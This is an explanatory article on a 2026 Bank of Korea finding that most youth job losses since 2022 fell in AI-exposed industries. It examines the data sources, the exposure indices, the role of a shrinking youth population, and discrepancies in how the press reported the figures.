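# The Bank of Korea's finding that youth job losses are concentrated in AI-exposed industries

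## What did the Bank of Korea find?

On 18 August 2026, economists at the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, published a short paper on the fall in youth employment. They found that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in June 2022. Of those lost jobs, 268,000 (94%) were in industries they class as highly exposed to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning that AI could do or assist a large part of the work. People in their 50s gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, mostly in the same highly exposed industries.

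The economists do not say that AI destroyed the jobs. Their paper is titled 청년고용 위축, AI 탓인가? ("Is AI to blame for shrinking youth employment?"), and its subtitle is about the changing career ladder, the sequence of jobs, starting at entry level, through which workers gain experience and skill. Newspapers were still citing the 94% in November 2026, often as proof that AI had destroyed the jobs.

Economists define exposure as a score for how much AI could do in an occupation or industry. It does not measure use, so an industry can be highly exposed even if its firms have adopted very little AI. Korean researchers set different upper age limits for "youth", and the limit in the August paper is 29.

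### The authors and their data

The paper comes from the employment research team in the Bank's Research Department, which Oh Sam-il heads. It appeared as a BOK Issue Note, part of a series of short research papers that give their authors' views and not the Bank's, so "the Bank of Korea found" is shorthand for what Oh's team found. The same team had published another issue note that June, 서, 오 and 윤 (2026), *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does adopting AI raise productivity?"), in which 오 is Oh Sam-il. Its first page carries a notice that the contents are the authors' personal views and a request that anyone reporting on them name the authors. Headline writers mostly ignore such requests, as Xinhua did in *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026).

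The team had published an earlier version of the finding ten months before, in *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment* (Oh and Han, 2025). That note reported that young people had lost 211,000 jobs over three years, 208,000 of them in highly exposed industries. If the team counted jobs the same way in both notes, young people lost another 74,000 jobs over roughly the next year, 60,000 of them in exposed industries. The exposed industries' share of losses was therefore 81% in the latest year, down from 99% over the previous three. Either the losses have begun to spread into less exposed work, or the team revised its data or its industry groups between the two notes.

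Oh and Han used the subscriber records of the National Pension Service, which runs Korea's main public pension. For the August note, the team also used the Economically Active Population Survey, which covers different people and is the monthly household survey behind Korea's official unemployment rate.

Employers must enrol most of their staff in the national pension, so the records show how many insured workers of each age an industry employs, with no sampling error. Oh and Han call them "a comprehensive administrative dataset", which is fair for ordinary payroll jobs. But civil servants, soldiers and private-school teachers have separate pension schemes, and most people who work under 60 hours a month for an employer aren't enrolled through their workplace. Freelancers contribute as individuals, so a 26-year-old web designer who leaves a company and does the same work freelance would probably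 count as a lost job.

The survey covers most of these people. Interviewers ask a sample of households whether each member aged 15 or over worked in a given week, and one hour of paid work counts as employment. The survey excludes conscripts, which matters for youth figures because most Korean men serve in their twenties. Its estimates also become unreliable for small groups, such as workers under 30 in publishing.

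Xinhua and other outlets credit the note's results to both sources without saying which number came from which. The 285,000 probably came from the pension records, because Oh and Han took the earlier version of the figure from those records and the survey points to a much steeper decline. *Employment Rose by More Than 100,000* (Financial News, 2026) reports that 191,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 were employed in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 45th consecutive month with a year-on-year fall. Since that loss came in the last year alone, after nearly three years of continuous decline, the survey's four-year total is unlikely to be as low as 285,000.

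The survey also gives a different picture of where the losses fell. Asia Business Daily's *190,000 Youth Jobs Lost... Half from 'High AI Exposure' Sectors*, a news analysis of the survey's microdata, traces 98,000 of the July fall, or about half, to two sectors: information and communications, and professional, scientific and technical services. It dates the shift towards such sectors to 2026, with earlier losses centred on manufacturing and on hotels and restaurants. This is somewhat at odds with the finding that 94% of the loss since 2022 was in exposed industries. Part of the gap arises because the Bank's researchers count many more industries as highly exposed than these two sectors. Some of the rest may be due to coverage, because many young restaurant workers have short hours, and the survey can capture the loss of jobs that never appeared in the pension records.

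### Why the count starts in 2022

Yonhap, the Korean news agency, explained in The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) that the researchers chose 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year. The baseline, June 2022, is five months before the release on 30 November. Comparing June with June also removes the seasonal swings in youth employment caused by graduation and summer jobs.

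Press accounts differ by a month on when the period starts. Yonhap gives June 2022 to June 2026, while Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026) gives July 2022 to June 2026. Both can be right, because comparing the number of jobs in June 2022 with the number in June 2026 measures the change over the 48 months from July 2022 to June 2026.

The baseline marks the arrival of a technology that Korean firms took up much later. 서 and colleagues report that 51.8% of Korean workers were using generative AI for work in 2025, but that only 9.6% of firms were using AI in a 2024 survey of businesses. Any effect on hiring should therefore be small in 2022 and 2023 and grow afterwards, but we can't tell from a single four-year total whether it did. One reason for caution is that youth employment had fallen year on year for 45 consecutive months by July 2026. The first fall was therefore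 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, which is far too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

### Jobs by age and by industry

The figures for the two age groups allow a simple breakdown. The column for other industries is the total minus the exposed group.

| Change in jobs held, June 2022 to June 2026 | Highly exposed industries | Other industries | All industries |
|---|---|---|---|
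| People aged 15 to 29 | −268,000 | −17,000 | −285,000 |
| People in their 50s | +173,000 | +57,000 | +230,000 |

Three quarters of the job gain among people in their 50s was in the exposed industries. A general slump in those industries would not produce job losses among young people alongside gains among older workers.

Each number in the table is a net change in how many people of a given age hold a job. For the young, it is the result of three flows:

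change in youth jobs = hires − exits − workers who turn 30

Workers also leave the youth count when they turn 30. If a programmer turns 30 and keeps her job, the number of youth jobs falls by one unless her employer hires someone younger. Similarly, the number of workers in their 50s rises whenever a worker turns 50. Because the generations now entering the Korean labour market are smaller than those ahead of them, ageing alone lowers the youth figure in the table and raises the figure for people in their 50s. According to Yonhap, the Bank said population decline may have contributed significantly.

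Among the AI-exposed industries, youth employment fell most steeply in knowledge services. Since June 2022, it has fallen 31.4% in information services, 27.4% in publishing, 16.6% in computer programming, system integration and management, and 11.6% in professional services, according to 홍 (2026) in *AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

Some of these industry names are misleading in English. Korea's industrial classification counts software companies, including game studios, as publishing, so the 27.4% figure mostly reflects software and only partly books and newspapers. Information services are web portals, data hosting and similar businesses. Yonhap's English report calls them "IT services", which most readers would take to mean programming and system integration. Those firms belong to a separate industry, where the fall was about half as large.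 Professional services include law, accounting, advertising and consulting.

The percentages do not show which industry lost the most jobs, because the news reports do not give the number of young workers each industry started with. An 11.6% fall in a large industry can mean more lost jobs than a 31.4% fall in a small one. The four industries are only the part of the exposed group where the proportional drop was most visible.

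The Bank of Korea also compared industries by how they use AI. According to Xinhua, youth employment fell severely in industries that use AI mainly for automation, doing a task in place of a person, while the fall was limited in industries that use it for augmentation, helping a person do the task. Of the August results, this one bears most directly on whether AI itself plays a part, since there is no obvious reason why population decline would hit automating industries harder. But the industries also differ in many other ways. For example, firms already short of money may both automate and stop recruiting. Neither Xinhua nor Asia Business Daily reports how large the difference between the two groups was.

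### Fewer hired, more leaving

The team found that the number of young workers fell both because employers took on fewer of them and because more of them left.

Asia Business Daily reported that people aged 15 to 29 made up 36.9% of new hires on average in 2014–2019 and 29.3% in 2024–2026, a decline of about a fifth in their share. The Bank's researchers identify this as the clearest change in the data, and add that most of the main employment indicators have not changed significantly as AI has spread.

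This figure is a share of hires across the labour market, so it doesn't directly measure how many young people found work. It would fall if firms hired as many young people as before but more people over 50, or if young people became a smaller part of the population. The two averages also leave out 2020 to 2023, so they can't show when the decline began, and it could have started well before ChatGPT. There is separate evidence that entry has become harder. In an issue note that October, a different team at the Bank found that the number of young people entering the "primary" labour market, which has better pay and more secure jobs, had shrunk by about 15 to 20%, as 홍 (2026) reported in *AI에 밀리고 경력직에 치이고⋯저임금 일자리 내몰린 청년들*.

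Asia Business Daily puts the number of young people leaving jobs in highly exposed industries at 37,000 for 2016–2019 and 49,000 for the past four years, a rise of about 32%. It does not say whether these are totals or averages. Monthly or yearly averages seem more likely, because industries with a net loss of 268,000 young workers would surely see more than 49,000 departures in four years. Both periods last four years, so the rise is about 32% either way.

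The newspaper describes these people as having "lost their jobs", but the data don't support that, because people also leave a job to study, do military service or work somewhere else. According to iNews24, the researchers address part of this objection by writing that some of those who left became unemployed, so the increase does not reflect only moves between firms or to better jobs. The coverage does not give their number, and "some" could be a small minority. The rise is also in the number of exits, which would grow if the exposed industries employed more young people after 2022 than in 2016–2019, even if each person's chance of leaving had stayed the same.

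Oh concluded from the exits that young people are gaining less experience through continued employment, he told Asia Business Daily. Someone who leaves an entry-level job after a year misses most of the training it is meant to provide.

### Unemployment among graduates

The team also compared young people by education, reasoning that graduates do more of the analytical and written work that generative AI can perform. Newspapers misreported the result of this comparison more than any other finding.

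According to Yonhap, the unemployment rate among young people with a university degree averaged 8.2% from 2019 to 2022 and 7.0% after 2022. Among those who had finished secondary school or junior college, the average fell from 8.0% to 5.4%.

| Youth unemployment rate | University graduates | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2019–2022 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 0.2 points |
| Average after 2022 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 1.6 points |
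| Change | −1.2 points | −2.6 points | +1.4 points |

Unemployment fell among young graduates, but by less than half as much as among other young people, and the gap between the two groups widened by 1.4 percentage points. Graduates used to face about the same risk of unemployment as their less educated peers, and now they face a higher one. Asia Business Daily wrote that the graduate rate had "increased to 7.0%" since the introduction of generative AI, but this contradicts Yonhap's figure of 8.2% for the years before.

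The wider gap fits the idea that AI hurts graduates in particular, but it could have other causes. The earlier period includes the pandemic, which closed restaurants and shops and so probably raised unemployment most among young people without degrees. Their rate would then have had further to fall when those businesses reopened, whatever happened to graduate jobs. Four-year averages also don't show recent changes. Financial News reported that youth unemployment rose more sharply in July 2026 than at any time in the previous five and a half years.

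Youth unemployment is lower even though young people hold far fewer jobs, partly because of how the rate is calculated. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job, so a smaller generation can have both fewer jobs and a lower rate, and people who give up looking are not counted. According to the October issue note, youth unemployment and employment rates look better than in the 2010s, as 송 (2026) reported in *AI에 밀려… 청년층 정규직 진입 장벽 높아져*, but the quality of young people's jobs has worsened. The note offers this as another reason for the lower unemployment rate: young Koreans stayed unemployed in earlier slumps while they waited for a good job, but more of them now settle for temporary, daily or part-time work and so are not counted as unemployed.

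Oh's team tried to capture some of this with a broader rate, which adds people who have a job but want more work. iNews24 reports that before ChatGPT this rate was slightly lower for graduates than for other young people. Since November 2022 it has averaged 9.4% for graduates and 8.5% for the rest, a reversal also seen in ordinary unemployment. The gap is 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ordinary unemployment, because underemployment is more common among those without a degree. Quoting only the larger gap therefore overstates how far graduates have fallen behind.

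The 9.4% is also much lower than another Korean statistic with almost the same name. The widest official "extended" unemployment rate for people aged 15 to 29 was 17.4% in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *It's Hard to Take the First Step into Society* (2026). It includes people outside the labour force who want a job and could take one, and people who have looked for work but could not start at once. The two rates are not comparable.

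### What the authors conclude

서울신문's *일 잘하는 AI 신입, 청년부터 밀어냈다* (2026) reported that, in the Bank's view, AI is rapidly reducing jobs for young people, especially graduates. The headline describes AI as a capable new recruit who has pushed young people out first. Oh's own statements that day were considerably weaker.

Oh's statements about AI's role varied in strength. Yonhap's English report quotes him as saying that "we cannot say that AI is entirely behind the reduction in youth employment", which is compatible with AI causing most of it. He told iNews24 that it is difficult to conclude that AI is even a main cause of the recent deterioration. This second statement is much more cautious, and it is closer to the summary in MLex's *AI accelerates shifts behind South Korean youth job losses, central bank says* (2026), which attributes the changes at least partly to AI speeding up shifts in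 hiring and working practices that had already begun. Oh named several of these shifts to Asia Business Daily, including the correction after excessive hiring around the pandemic and employers' long-standing preference for experienced recruits.

He also does not treat the losses as permanent. He told the same newspaper that young people use AI the most and adapt to it fastest, and could eventually gain the most from higher productivity and new kinds of work. He doubts that companies will keep depleting their supply of future senior staff to save money in the short term. His team proposes policies that favour training over hiring subsidies, on the assumption that firms and governments can still rebuild the career ladder.

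Oh prefers to describe AI as a factor that accelerates or amplifies existing changes, not as the culprit. This is still a causal claim, because if AI sped up the decline, some of the 268,000 jobs would exist today without it. Oh did not say how many jobs in his remarks to Yonhap, iNews24 and Asia Business Daily.

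## What counts as a highly exposed industry, and what does the 94% mean?

The 94% is striking only if the highly exposed industries employed much less than 94% of young workers to begin with. In their first note, Oh and Han classed half of all industries as highly exposed, including hospitals and schools as well as the software and professional firms that newspapers mention.

### How economists score an industry

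Economists cannot observe exposure directly, so they calculate it from descriptions of jobs. The best-known index is by the computer scientist Edward Felten and two colleagues. Oh previously applied it to Korean jobs with other Bank of Korea and International Monetary Fund economists in *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). *Transforming the Future* describes exposure as the overlap between what AI can do and the skills an occupation requires.

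Felten's group starts with a list of human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity, and scores each by how closely it relates to things AI can do, such as recognising images or producing text. Other researchers rate tasks instead of abilities, but the next two steps are much the same. The first combines the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in that occupation:

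occupation score = sum of (importance of each ability × its AI score) ÷ sum of the importances

The second averages the occupations in an industry, weighted by how many people work in each:

industry score = sum of (share of the industry's workers in each occupation × that occupation's score)

In a hypothetical software industry, 70% of workers are programmers with an exposure score of 80, 20% are clerks with a score of 70, and 10% are cleaners with a score of 10. The industry's score is 56 + 14 + 1 = 71. If the cut-off is 50, every job there, including the cleaners' jobs, counts as a job in a highly exposed industry. An accountant at a shipyard has a highly exposed occupation but may well work in an industry that falls below the cut-off.

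The weights normally cover workers of all ages, so an industry's score can be too high or too low for its young workers if they do different work from their older colleagues.

Chang and colleagues also use an index of complementarity, which measures how likely AI is, given the nature of a job, to assist the worker rather than replace them. A surgeon and a data-entry clerk can both be highly exposed, but the surgeon's job has much higher complementarity. The 94% figure does not account for this difference because it is based on industries grouped by exposure alone.

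Other indices rank jobs quite differently. In 2023 Oh's team used one that counts how many AI patents relate to an occupation's tasks. Daum's *Korea could see 3.41 mn jobs replaced by AI technology* explains that the team adapted it from the work of Michael Webb at Stanford and converted it to Korea's classification of occupations. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Taking Jobs from Highly Educated Professionals like Doctors and Accountants*, chemical engineering technicians, power plant operators and metallurgical technicians had the highest scores, while journalists and university professors had low ones. Oh attributed the journalists' low score to the face-to-face interviews and relationships with sources that investigative reporting needs.

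The team concluded in 2023 that 12% of Korean jobs were highly likely to be replaced. Just over a year later, Chang and colleagues estimated that about half of Korean jobs were in highly exposed occupations. Both figures can be right, because a job can be exposed without being likely to disappear. But they show how much such estimates depend on the index and cutoff researchers choose.

### What the Bank's researchers put in the group

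Oh and Han drew the line in the middle. They ranked industries by AI exposure and counted the top 50% as highly exposed.

They probably used Felten's index, not the patent-based one. They also compare industries by complementarity, and the complementarity index that Chang and colleagues use was designed to go with Felten's. Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years* also lists education among the highly exposed industries, which would be odd under the patent-based index because university professors score low on it.

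The reports by Yonhap, Asia Business Daily and iNews24 on the August note give neither the index nor the cut-off. The method is probably the same in both notes, because the same team wrote them and press accounts of both name the same four industries as examples. If the methods differ, any comparison between the two notes is unreliable.

Besides those four industries, the 2025 group includes health care, educational services and air transport. It almost certainly includes finance and insurance too, because Chang and colleagues find that both clerical and professional occupations are highly exposed, and banks and insurers employ few people in other occupations. Much of public administration would belong in the group for the same reason, though the pension records leave out civil servants.

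The choice of index matters most for manufacturing. The patent-based index ranks it among the most exposed sectors because many AI patents concern factory equipment and monitoring systems. Felten's index tends to rank factory work low because the work depends on physical abilities. Korean factories employ many young people, and manufacturing was one of the sectors where youth job losses were concentrated before 2026. Under the patent-based index, many of those losses would count as being in highly exposed industries.

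### How concentrated were the losses?

To judge the 94%, we need to know what share of young workers the exposed industries employed in June 2022. Call that share s, and call the total number of youth jobs T. The exposed industries then had s × T youth jobs and lost 268,000 of them, while the others had (1 − s) × T and lost 17,000. Dividing one rate of loss by the other removes T:

relative rate of loss = (268 ÷ 17) × (1 − s) ÷ s

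| Exposed industries' share of youth jobs in 2022 (s) | How many times faster they lost youth jobs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8 |
| 60% | 10.5 |
| 70% | 6.8 |
| 80% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1.8 |
| 94% | 1.0 |

So the same 94% could mean that exposed industries shed young workers sixteen times as fast as the rest, or no faster at all.

News reports on the two notes do not give s, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Asia Business Daily reported in October 2025 that youth employment had fallen by an average of 15% in exposed industries with low complementarity and 9% in those with high complementarity. The exposed industries had lost 208,000 youth jobs by then, which should be between 9% and 15% of the youth jobs they had in 2022. That would mean they had between 1.4 million and 2.3 million youth jobs in 2022.

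Chang and colleagues found that highly exposed occupations with low complementarity make up 27% of Korean employment, and those with high complementarity 24%. If youth jobs in the exposed industries split between these two groups in about the same proportions, they fell by about 12% on average, from about 1.7 million.

We also need T, the total number of youth jobs. The pension records cover about 16 million people, according to Asia Business Daily. If we assume that 15% to 20% of them were under 30, there were between 2.4 million and 3.2 million youth jobs. That puts s, the share of those jobs in exposed industries, between 53% and 71%, which means exposed industries lost youth jobs at roughly 6 to 14 times the rate elsewhere.

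This calculation is rough, mainly because of the two averages. If the researchers weighted small and large industries equally when they calculated the 15% and the 9%, the true starting number could be well outside the range. In the worst case, 2.3 million of the 2.4 million jobs would have been exposed, so s would be 96% and the losses would not be concentrated at all. That is hard to believe, because restaurants, hotels and building sites would then have employed almost none of Korea's insured young workers. A value below 50% is also unlikely, because about half of all Korean jobs are in highly exposed occupations, and Chang and colleagues find that younger workers are more likely than older ones to hold such jobs.

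On these estimates, youth employment fell over four years by about 16% in the exposed half of the economy and by 1% to 2.5% in the other half. The losses therefore seem to be concentrated in exposed industries, but less so than if 94% of them had fallen in a few technology industries.

The estimates also suggest that a large part of the 268,000 lost youth jobs came from exposed industries other than the four named in the press. Youth employment fell 16.6% in computer programming, which is about the average for the whole group, and 11.6% in professional services, which is less than average. Even if all four industries had shrunk as fast as information services, which lost 31.4%, they would have needed about 850,000 young employees in 2022 to account for all 268,000 losses. That is half of all the youth jobs in the exposed industries, which is implausible because the group also includes hospitals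 and schools.

### A share of a net loss

The 285,000 is a net figure across industries as well as across people: some industries gained young workers while others lost them.

This makes the percentage sensitive to job changes in the less exposed industries. If those industries had gained 15,000 youth jobs instead of losing 17,000, the net loss would have been 253,000 and the exposed industries' share of it would have been 106%, even though they lost the same number of jobs.

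Something similar happened with people in their 50s. Between the two notes, their total job gain rose by 21,000, from 209,000 to 230,000, while their gain in exposed industries rose by 27,000, from 146,000 to 173,000. If the two counts are comparable, workers in their 50s lost 6,000 jobs in other industries, so exposed industries accounted for 129% of the increase.

A narrower definition of "highly exposed" can raise the share if it leaves out industries that added youth jobs. The exposed group includes health care, education and air transport, where youth employment did not fall, according to the October 2025 figures. Suppose these three industries gained 30,000 youth jobs over the four years. Leaving them out would increase the group's loss to 298,000 and its share of the total from 94% to 105%.

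A small net change can also hide large gains and losses within a group. The less exposed industries lost only 3,000 youth jobs in the three years to July 2025, although the household survey shows that youth losses in this period were concentrated in manufacturing and in hotels and restaurants. Either other industries in the less exposed group gained almost as many young workers as factories lost, at least among people with a workplace pension, or some of the factories are in the exposed group.

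### Has the concentration eased?

The October 2025 note covers July 2022 to July 2025, so comparing it with the August note gives a rough picture of the next eleven months.

| Change in jobs held | By July 2025 | By June 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 to 29, highly exposed industries | −208,000 | −268,000 | −60,000 |
| Aged 15 to 29, other industries | −3,000 | −17,000 | −14,000 |
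| Aged 15 to 29, all industries | −211,000 | −285,000 | −74,000 |
| In their 50s, highly exposed industries | +146,000 | +173,000 | +27,000 |
| In their 50s, other industries | +63,000 | +57,000 | −6,000 |
| In their 50s, all industries | +209,000 | +230,000 | +21,000 |

The exposed industries' share of youth losses fell from 98.6% to 81% because the other industries, where youth employment had been flat, began to lose more than 1,000 youth jobs a month. The exposed industries kept losing youth jobs at nearly the same pace, about 5,800 a month before July 2025 and about 5,500 a month afterwards.

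Within the exposed group, youth job losses sped up in computer programming. The industry had 11.2% fewer young workers in July 2025 than in 2022, and 16.6% fewer by June 2026. It lost about 0.3% of its original youth jobs a month in the first three years and about 0.5% a month in the final eleven months. Losses sped up only slightly in publishing, information services and professional services. Since the group's total losses did not speed up, losses in some of its other industries must have slowed, or some of those industries must have gained young workers.

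The fall from 98.6% to 81% depends on a small number of jobs. If 10,000 of the 14,000 jobs lost in the other industries came from a revision to the data, the exposed industries' share in the final eleven months would be 94%, only slightly lower than before. There are reasons to suspect some change of this kind. The baseline may have moved from July to June 2022, which could affect the count because youth employment is seasonal. Employers also report some hires and departures late, so the latest months in administrative records are often revised.

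Asia Business Daily used the household survey to trace 98,000 lost youth jobs to two sectors in the year to July 2026, far more than the loss of about 60,000 that pension records show for the entire exposed group over almost the same period. Both figures can be correct if other exposed industries hired more young people, or if many of the 98,000 had no workplace pension. Sampling error in the survey could also explain part of the gap.

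Park (2026), in *Young Korean workers hit hardest as AI automation slashes jobs*, uses the survey result to report that more than half of the losses were in industries "heavily exposed" to AI. That phrase does not mean the same thing as the Bank's "highly exposed". Park's share is about 51% and covers two sectors, while the Bank's share for roughly the same year is 81% and covers half of all industries.

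### What exposure leaves out

Few firms in the exposed industries were using AI in 2022, when the Bank's count begins. Chang and colleagues report that 4.3% of Korean firms used it that year, up from 1.4% in 2017. The rate was highest in information and communications, at about 18%. Adoption has risen since then, but an exposure score cannot show which of these industries adopted AI.

In surveys of actual AI use, time savings follow a different pattern from exposure scores. 서 and colleagues estimate that using AI reduces working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half a week, and that less skilled workers save more, whereas exposure tends to rise with education and income. The two sometimes diverge even among highly educated workers. In figures Asia Business Daily reported in October 2025, people with master's degrees saved 7.6% of their working time and people with doctorates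 saved 3.7%, though there is little reason to think that doctorate holders have less exposed jobs.

Exposure does not predict job losses either. 백 and Lee (2025), in *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Exposure Across Industries*, applied the industry version of Felten's index to Korea for 2019 to 2022 and found that more exposed industries tended to have higher employment. They suggest higher productivity may be the reason. Their study covers workers of all ages and ends just as ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't conflict with the Bank's finding about young people since then. But it means that a link between exposure and falling youth employment needs an explanation, because it doesn't follow from the definition of exposure.

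Oh and Han count pension subscribers by age and industry, not by occupation. A software company reduces youth employment in a highly exposed industry whether it stops hiring junior programmers or closes its staff canteen, and the figures do not show which happened. A steelworks that replaces its young bookkeepers with AI would probably add to the losses in the less exposed group. Counting by occupation avoids this problem and can change the result. 홍 (2026), in *AI가 만든 일자리 25만개⋯신입사원 몫은 줄었다*, reports that another team at the Bank found 247,000 more people working in occupations highly exposed to generative AI than three years earlier, although the number in their 20s had fallen.

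## How much of the loss comes from there being fewer young people?

South Korea had 773,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 in May 2026 than in May 2022, a drop of 9%. This decline accounts for a little over half of the fall in youth employment in the official household survey. It could account for most or all of the smaller fall in the Bank of Korea's count, but it could not explain why that fall is concentrated in AI-exposed industries.

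In mid-2023, when youth employment had been falling for eight months, the statistics office attributed part of the decline to Korea's shrinking working population, according to KED Global's *Shrinking youth jobs cast shadow over S.Korea’s labor market*. The Bank's August paper also named population as a possible major contributor, and IANS (2026) adds that AI "may have accelerated the trend". IANS does not estimate either effect, but the population effect can be estimated from official statistics.

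### Splitting the fall in two

The number of young people in work depends on how many young people there are and on their employment rate, the share who have a job. Any change in the number therefore has two parts:

change in jobs = (change in population × old employment rate) + (new population × change in employment rate)

The population part is the change we would see if young people were as likely to work as before. The rate part is the rest of the change. One part can lower employment while the other raises it. In October 2026, 32,000 fewer people in their 40s had jobs than a year earlier, but their employment rate had risen to 81.0% because there were 101,000 fewer people of that age (Kim, 2026, *취업자 4개월 연속 10만명대 증가…청년 취업자 48개월째·40대 8개월째 감소*).

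The statistics office surveys young people in detail each May, one month before the dates the Bank uses. *The First Employment of Young Adults Delayed* (Kwon, 2022) gives the figures for the start of the period, and *More Than 3 Years Unemployed Even After Graduation* (Financial News, 2026) gives those for the end.

| Ages 15 to 29 | May 2022 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 8,595,000 | 7,822,000 | −773,000 |
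| Employed | 4,104,000 | 3,427,000 | −677,000 |
| Employment rate | 47.75% | 43.81% | −3.94 points |

The number of young people fell by 773,000. At the old employment rate of 47.75%, that accounts for 369,000 of the lost jobs. The employment rate also fell by 3.94 percentage points, which accounts for another 308,000 jobs among the remaining 7,822,000 young people. The smaller population therefore accounts for 55% of the fall in employment. If we use the new employment rate in the first calculation, which is just as defensible, the share is 50%.

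May 2026 was unusual, with the sharpest fall in youth employment since January 2021, so June is a useful check. Asia Economy's *June Employment Increases Over 300,000 for Three Consecutive Months* implies that 4,064,000 young people had jobs in June 2022. The youth employment rate in June 2026 was 43.9%, according to Financial News' *Youth Employment Crisis Persists Despite Semiconductor Boom; Youth Jobs Fall by 200,000* (2026). If the youth population in each June was 10,000 to 15,000 lower than in May, about 3.43 million young people were working in June 2026. The four-year fall would then be about 635,000, and the decline in the youth population would account for 57% of it.

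### Population mattered most before 2025

The May 2026 survey also gives changes from a year earlier, so we can separate the latest year from the three before it.

| Change in youth employment | Population part | Rate part | Total | Share due to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2025 | −297,000 | −125,000 | −422,000 | 70% |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | −70,000 | −185,000 | −255,000 | 28% |

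For three years, youth employment fell mainly because there were fewer young people. Then the employment rate began to fall quickly. The June figures show the same acceleration, so it doesn't depend on a bad May. The rate fell by 0.4 percentage points in the year to June 2024, 1.0 in the next year and 1.7 in the year to June 2026.

The number of young people in work began its run of monthly falls in November 2022, too early for ChatGPT to be responsible. The youth employment rate, which adjusts for population size, began its unbroken run of falls only in May 2024. The past two and a half years are therefore the main period in which to look for an effect of AI on young people's chances of having a job.

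The monthly figures do not show a clear recovery. Youth employment fell by 175,000 year on year in January 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Youth Job Market Tightens Further* (2026). The year-on-year fall was 255,000 in May, 197,000 in June and 191,000 in July. It eased to 143,000 in August, according to Financial News' *Employment Rises by 184,000 in August; Youth Employment Falls by 143,000* (2026). Kim reports a fall of 147,000 in September and 196,000 in October, the 48th monthly fall in a row.

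The shrinking youth population can't explain why job losses accelerated, because it was shrinking faster before. Figures in 이, 지 and 김 (2022), published in the Korea Labor Institute's monthly review of labour statistics, *주요 노동동향*, imply that the population aged 15 to 29 fell by about 215,000 in the year to June 2022. Youth employment still rose by 105,000 that year. In the year to October 2026, the population fell by a smaller 141,000.

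Before 2022, the youth employment rate usually rose enough to more than offset the decline in the youth population. *청년 고용과 체감도* (2022), an article from the same institute, describes this pattern for the years up to 2019 and for the recovery from the pandemic. The recovery slowed in the third quarter of 2022, when employment growth dropped by about 100,000 although the population was falling at much the same pace as before. June 2022 is therefore a high starting point. The youth employment rate had just risen by 3.4 percentage points in a year, and the May 2026 rate of 43.8% is only slightly below that of May 2021.

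The simple formula probably understates the role of population, because it treats everyone aged 15 to 29 alike. Few teenagers work, while 71% of people aged 25 to 29 do. If the number of people in their twenties falls faster than the number of teenagers, the overall employment rate falls even if people of each age are as likely to have a job as before.

Changes in the ages of young people also seem to have contributed to the loss. For the year to October 2026, the simple formula attributes only 63,000 of the 196,000 lost jobs to population, about a third. But the employment rate fell by just 0.5 percentage points among those aged 25 to 29, and by 3.6 points among those aged 20 to 24. The published rates imply that the older group has about 3.2 million people and the younger one 2.2 million, so their falling rates account for roughly 16,000 and 78,000 of the lost jobs. The remaining half or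 so comes from changes in the number and ages of young people. If ages were shifting in the same way in earlier years, population explains more than 55% of the four-year fall.

### Why the survey shows a much larger loss

In the survey, youth employment fell by about 635,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, more than twice the Bank of Korea's 285,000.

Most of the gap must come from young workers who are in the survey but not in the pension records, which are probably the source of the Bank's figure. Statistics Korea's *2023년 8월 고용동향* (2023) warns users comparing the survey with surveys of businesses that it covers the self-employed, unpaid family workers, farm households and people doing manufacturing work at home. The survey also covers students who work a few hours a week. In May 2026, nearly one in five young people in work (667,000 of 3,427,000) were at school or university or on leave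 from their studies.

If the pension records covered about 2.8 million young workers in June 2022, the middle of the range estimated above, the survey included another 1.3 million outside them. The insured jobs fell by 285,000, or 10%. The others must then have fallen by about 350,000, or 28%. That decline would be 21% if the records covered 2.4 million workers and about 40% if they covered 3.2 million, so jobs outside the records shrank much faster across the whole range.

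The pattern of recent losses makes this plausible. People aged 20 to 24, many of them students, accounted for about 120,000 of the 196,000 jobs lost in the year to October 2026. Across all ages, the number of temporary employees fell by 107,000 and the number of day labourers by 53,000, while regular jobs grew by 287,000. Hotels and restaurants lost 137,000 workers.

Some of the gap may also come from existing jobs being added to the pension records. If a café owner enrols a part-time waiter who was previously uninsured, the number of insured jobs rises by one but employment does not change. According to *A Tug-of-War*, Mun's review of Korean youth employment policy, the government encourages this by paying 80% of pension contributions for up to three years for newly insured, lower-paid workers in firms with fewer than ten employees. Better enrolment would make the Bank's count fall more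 slowly than the number of jobs.

### Can a smaller generation explain the 94%?

If young people had been as likely to hold an insured job in 2026 as in 2022, the 9% fall in their population would have reduced the number of those jobs by 9%. For a starting number of 2.4 to 3.2 million, that is 216,000 to 288,000 jobs, or 76% to 101% of the Bank's total of 285,000. The smaller population may therefore explain most or all of the total loss.

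A smaller generation should reduce the number of young workers by about the same proportion in every industry. Exposed industries' share of the losses would then match their share of young workers, which is roughly estimated at 60%. The table below uses 1.7 million youth jobs in exposed industries and 1.1 million elsewhere.

| | Loss expected from a 9% fall | Actual loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
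| Highly exposed industries | 153,000 | 268,000 | 115,000 more |
| Other industries | 99,000 | 17,000 | 82,000 fewer |
| All industries | 252,000 | 285,000 | 33,000 more |

Exposed industries lost about 115,000 more youth jobs than the fall in the youth population would explain. This estimate is uncertain because the starting figures are uncertain. The excess is about 60,000 if exposed industries had 2.3 million youth jobs in 2022, and about 140,000 if they had 1.4 million. In either case, something besides the fall in the number of young people reduced youth employment in these industries.

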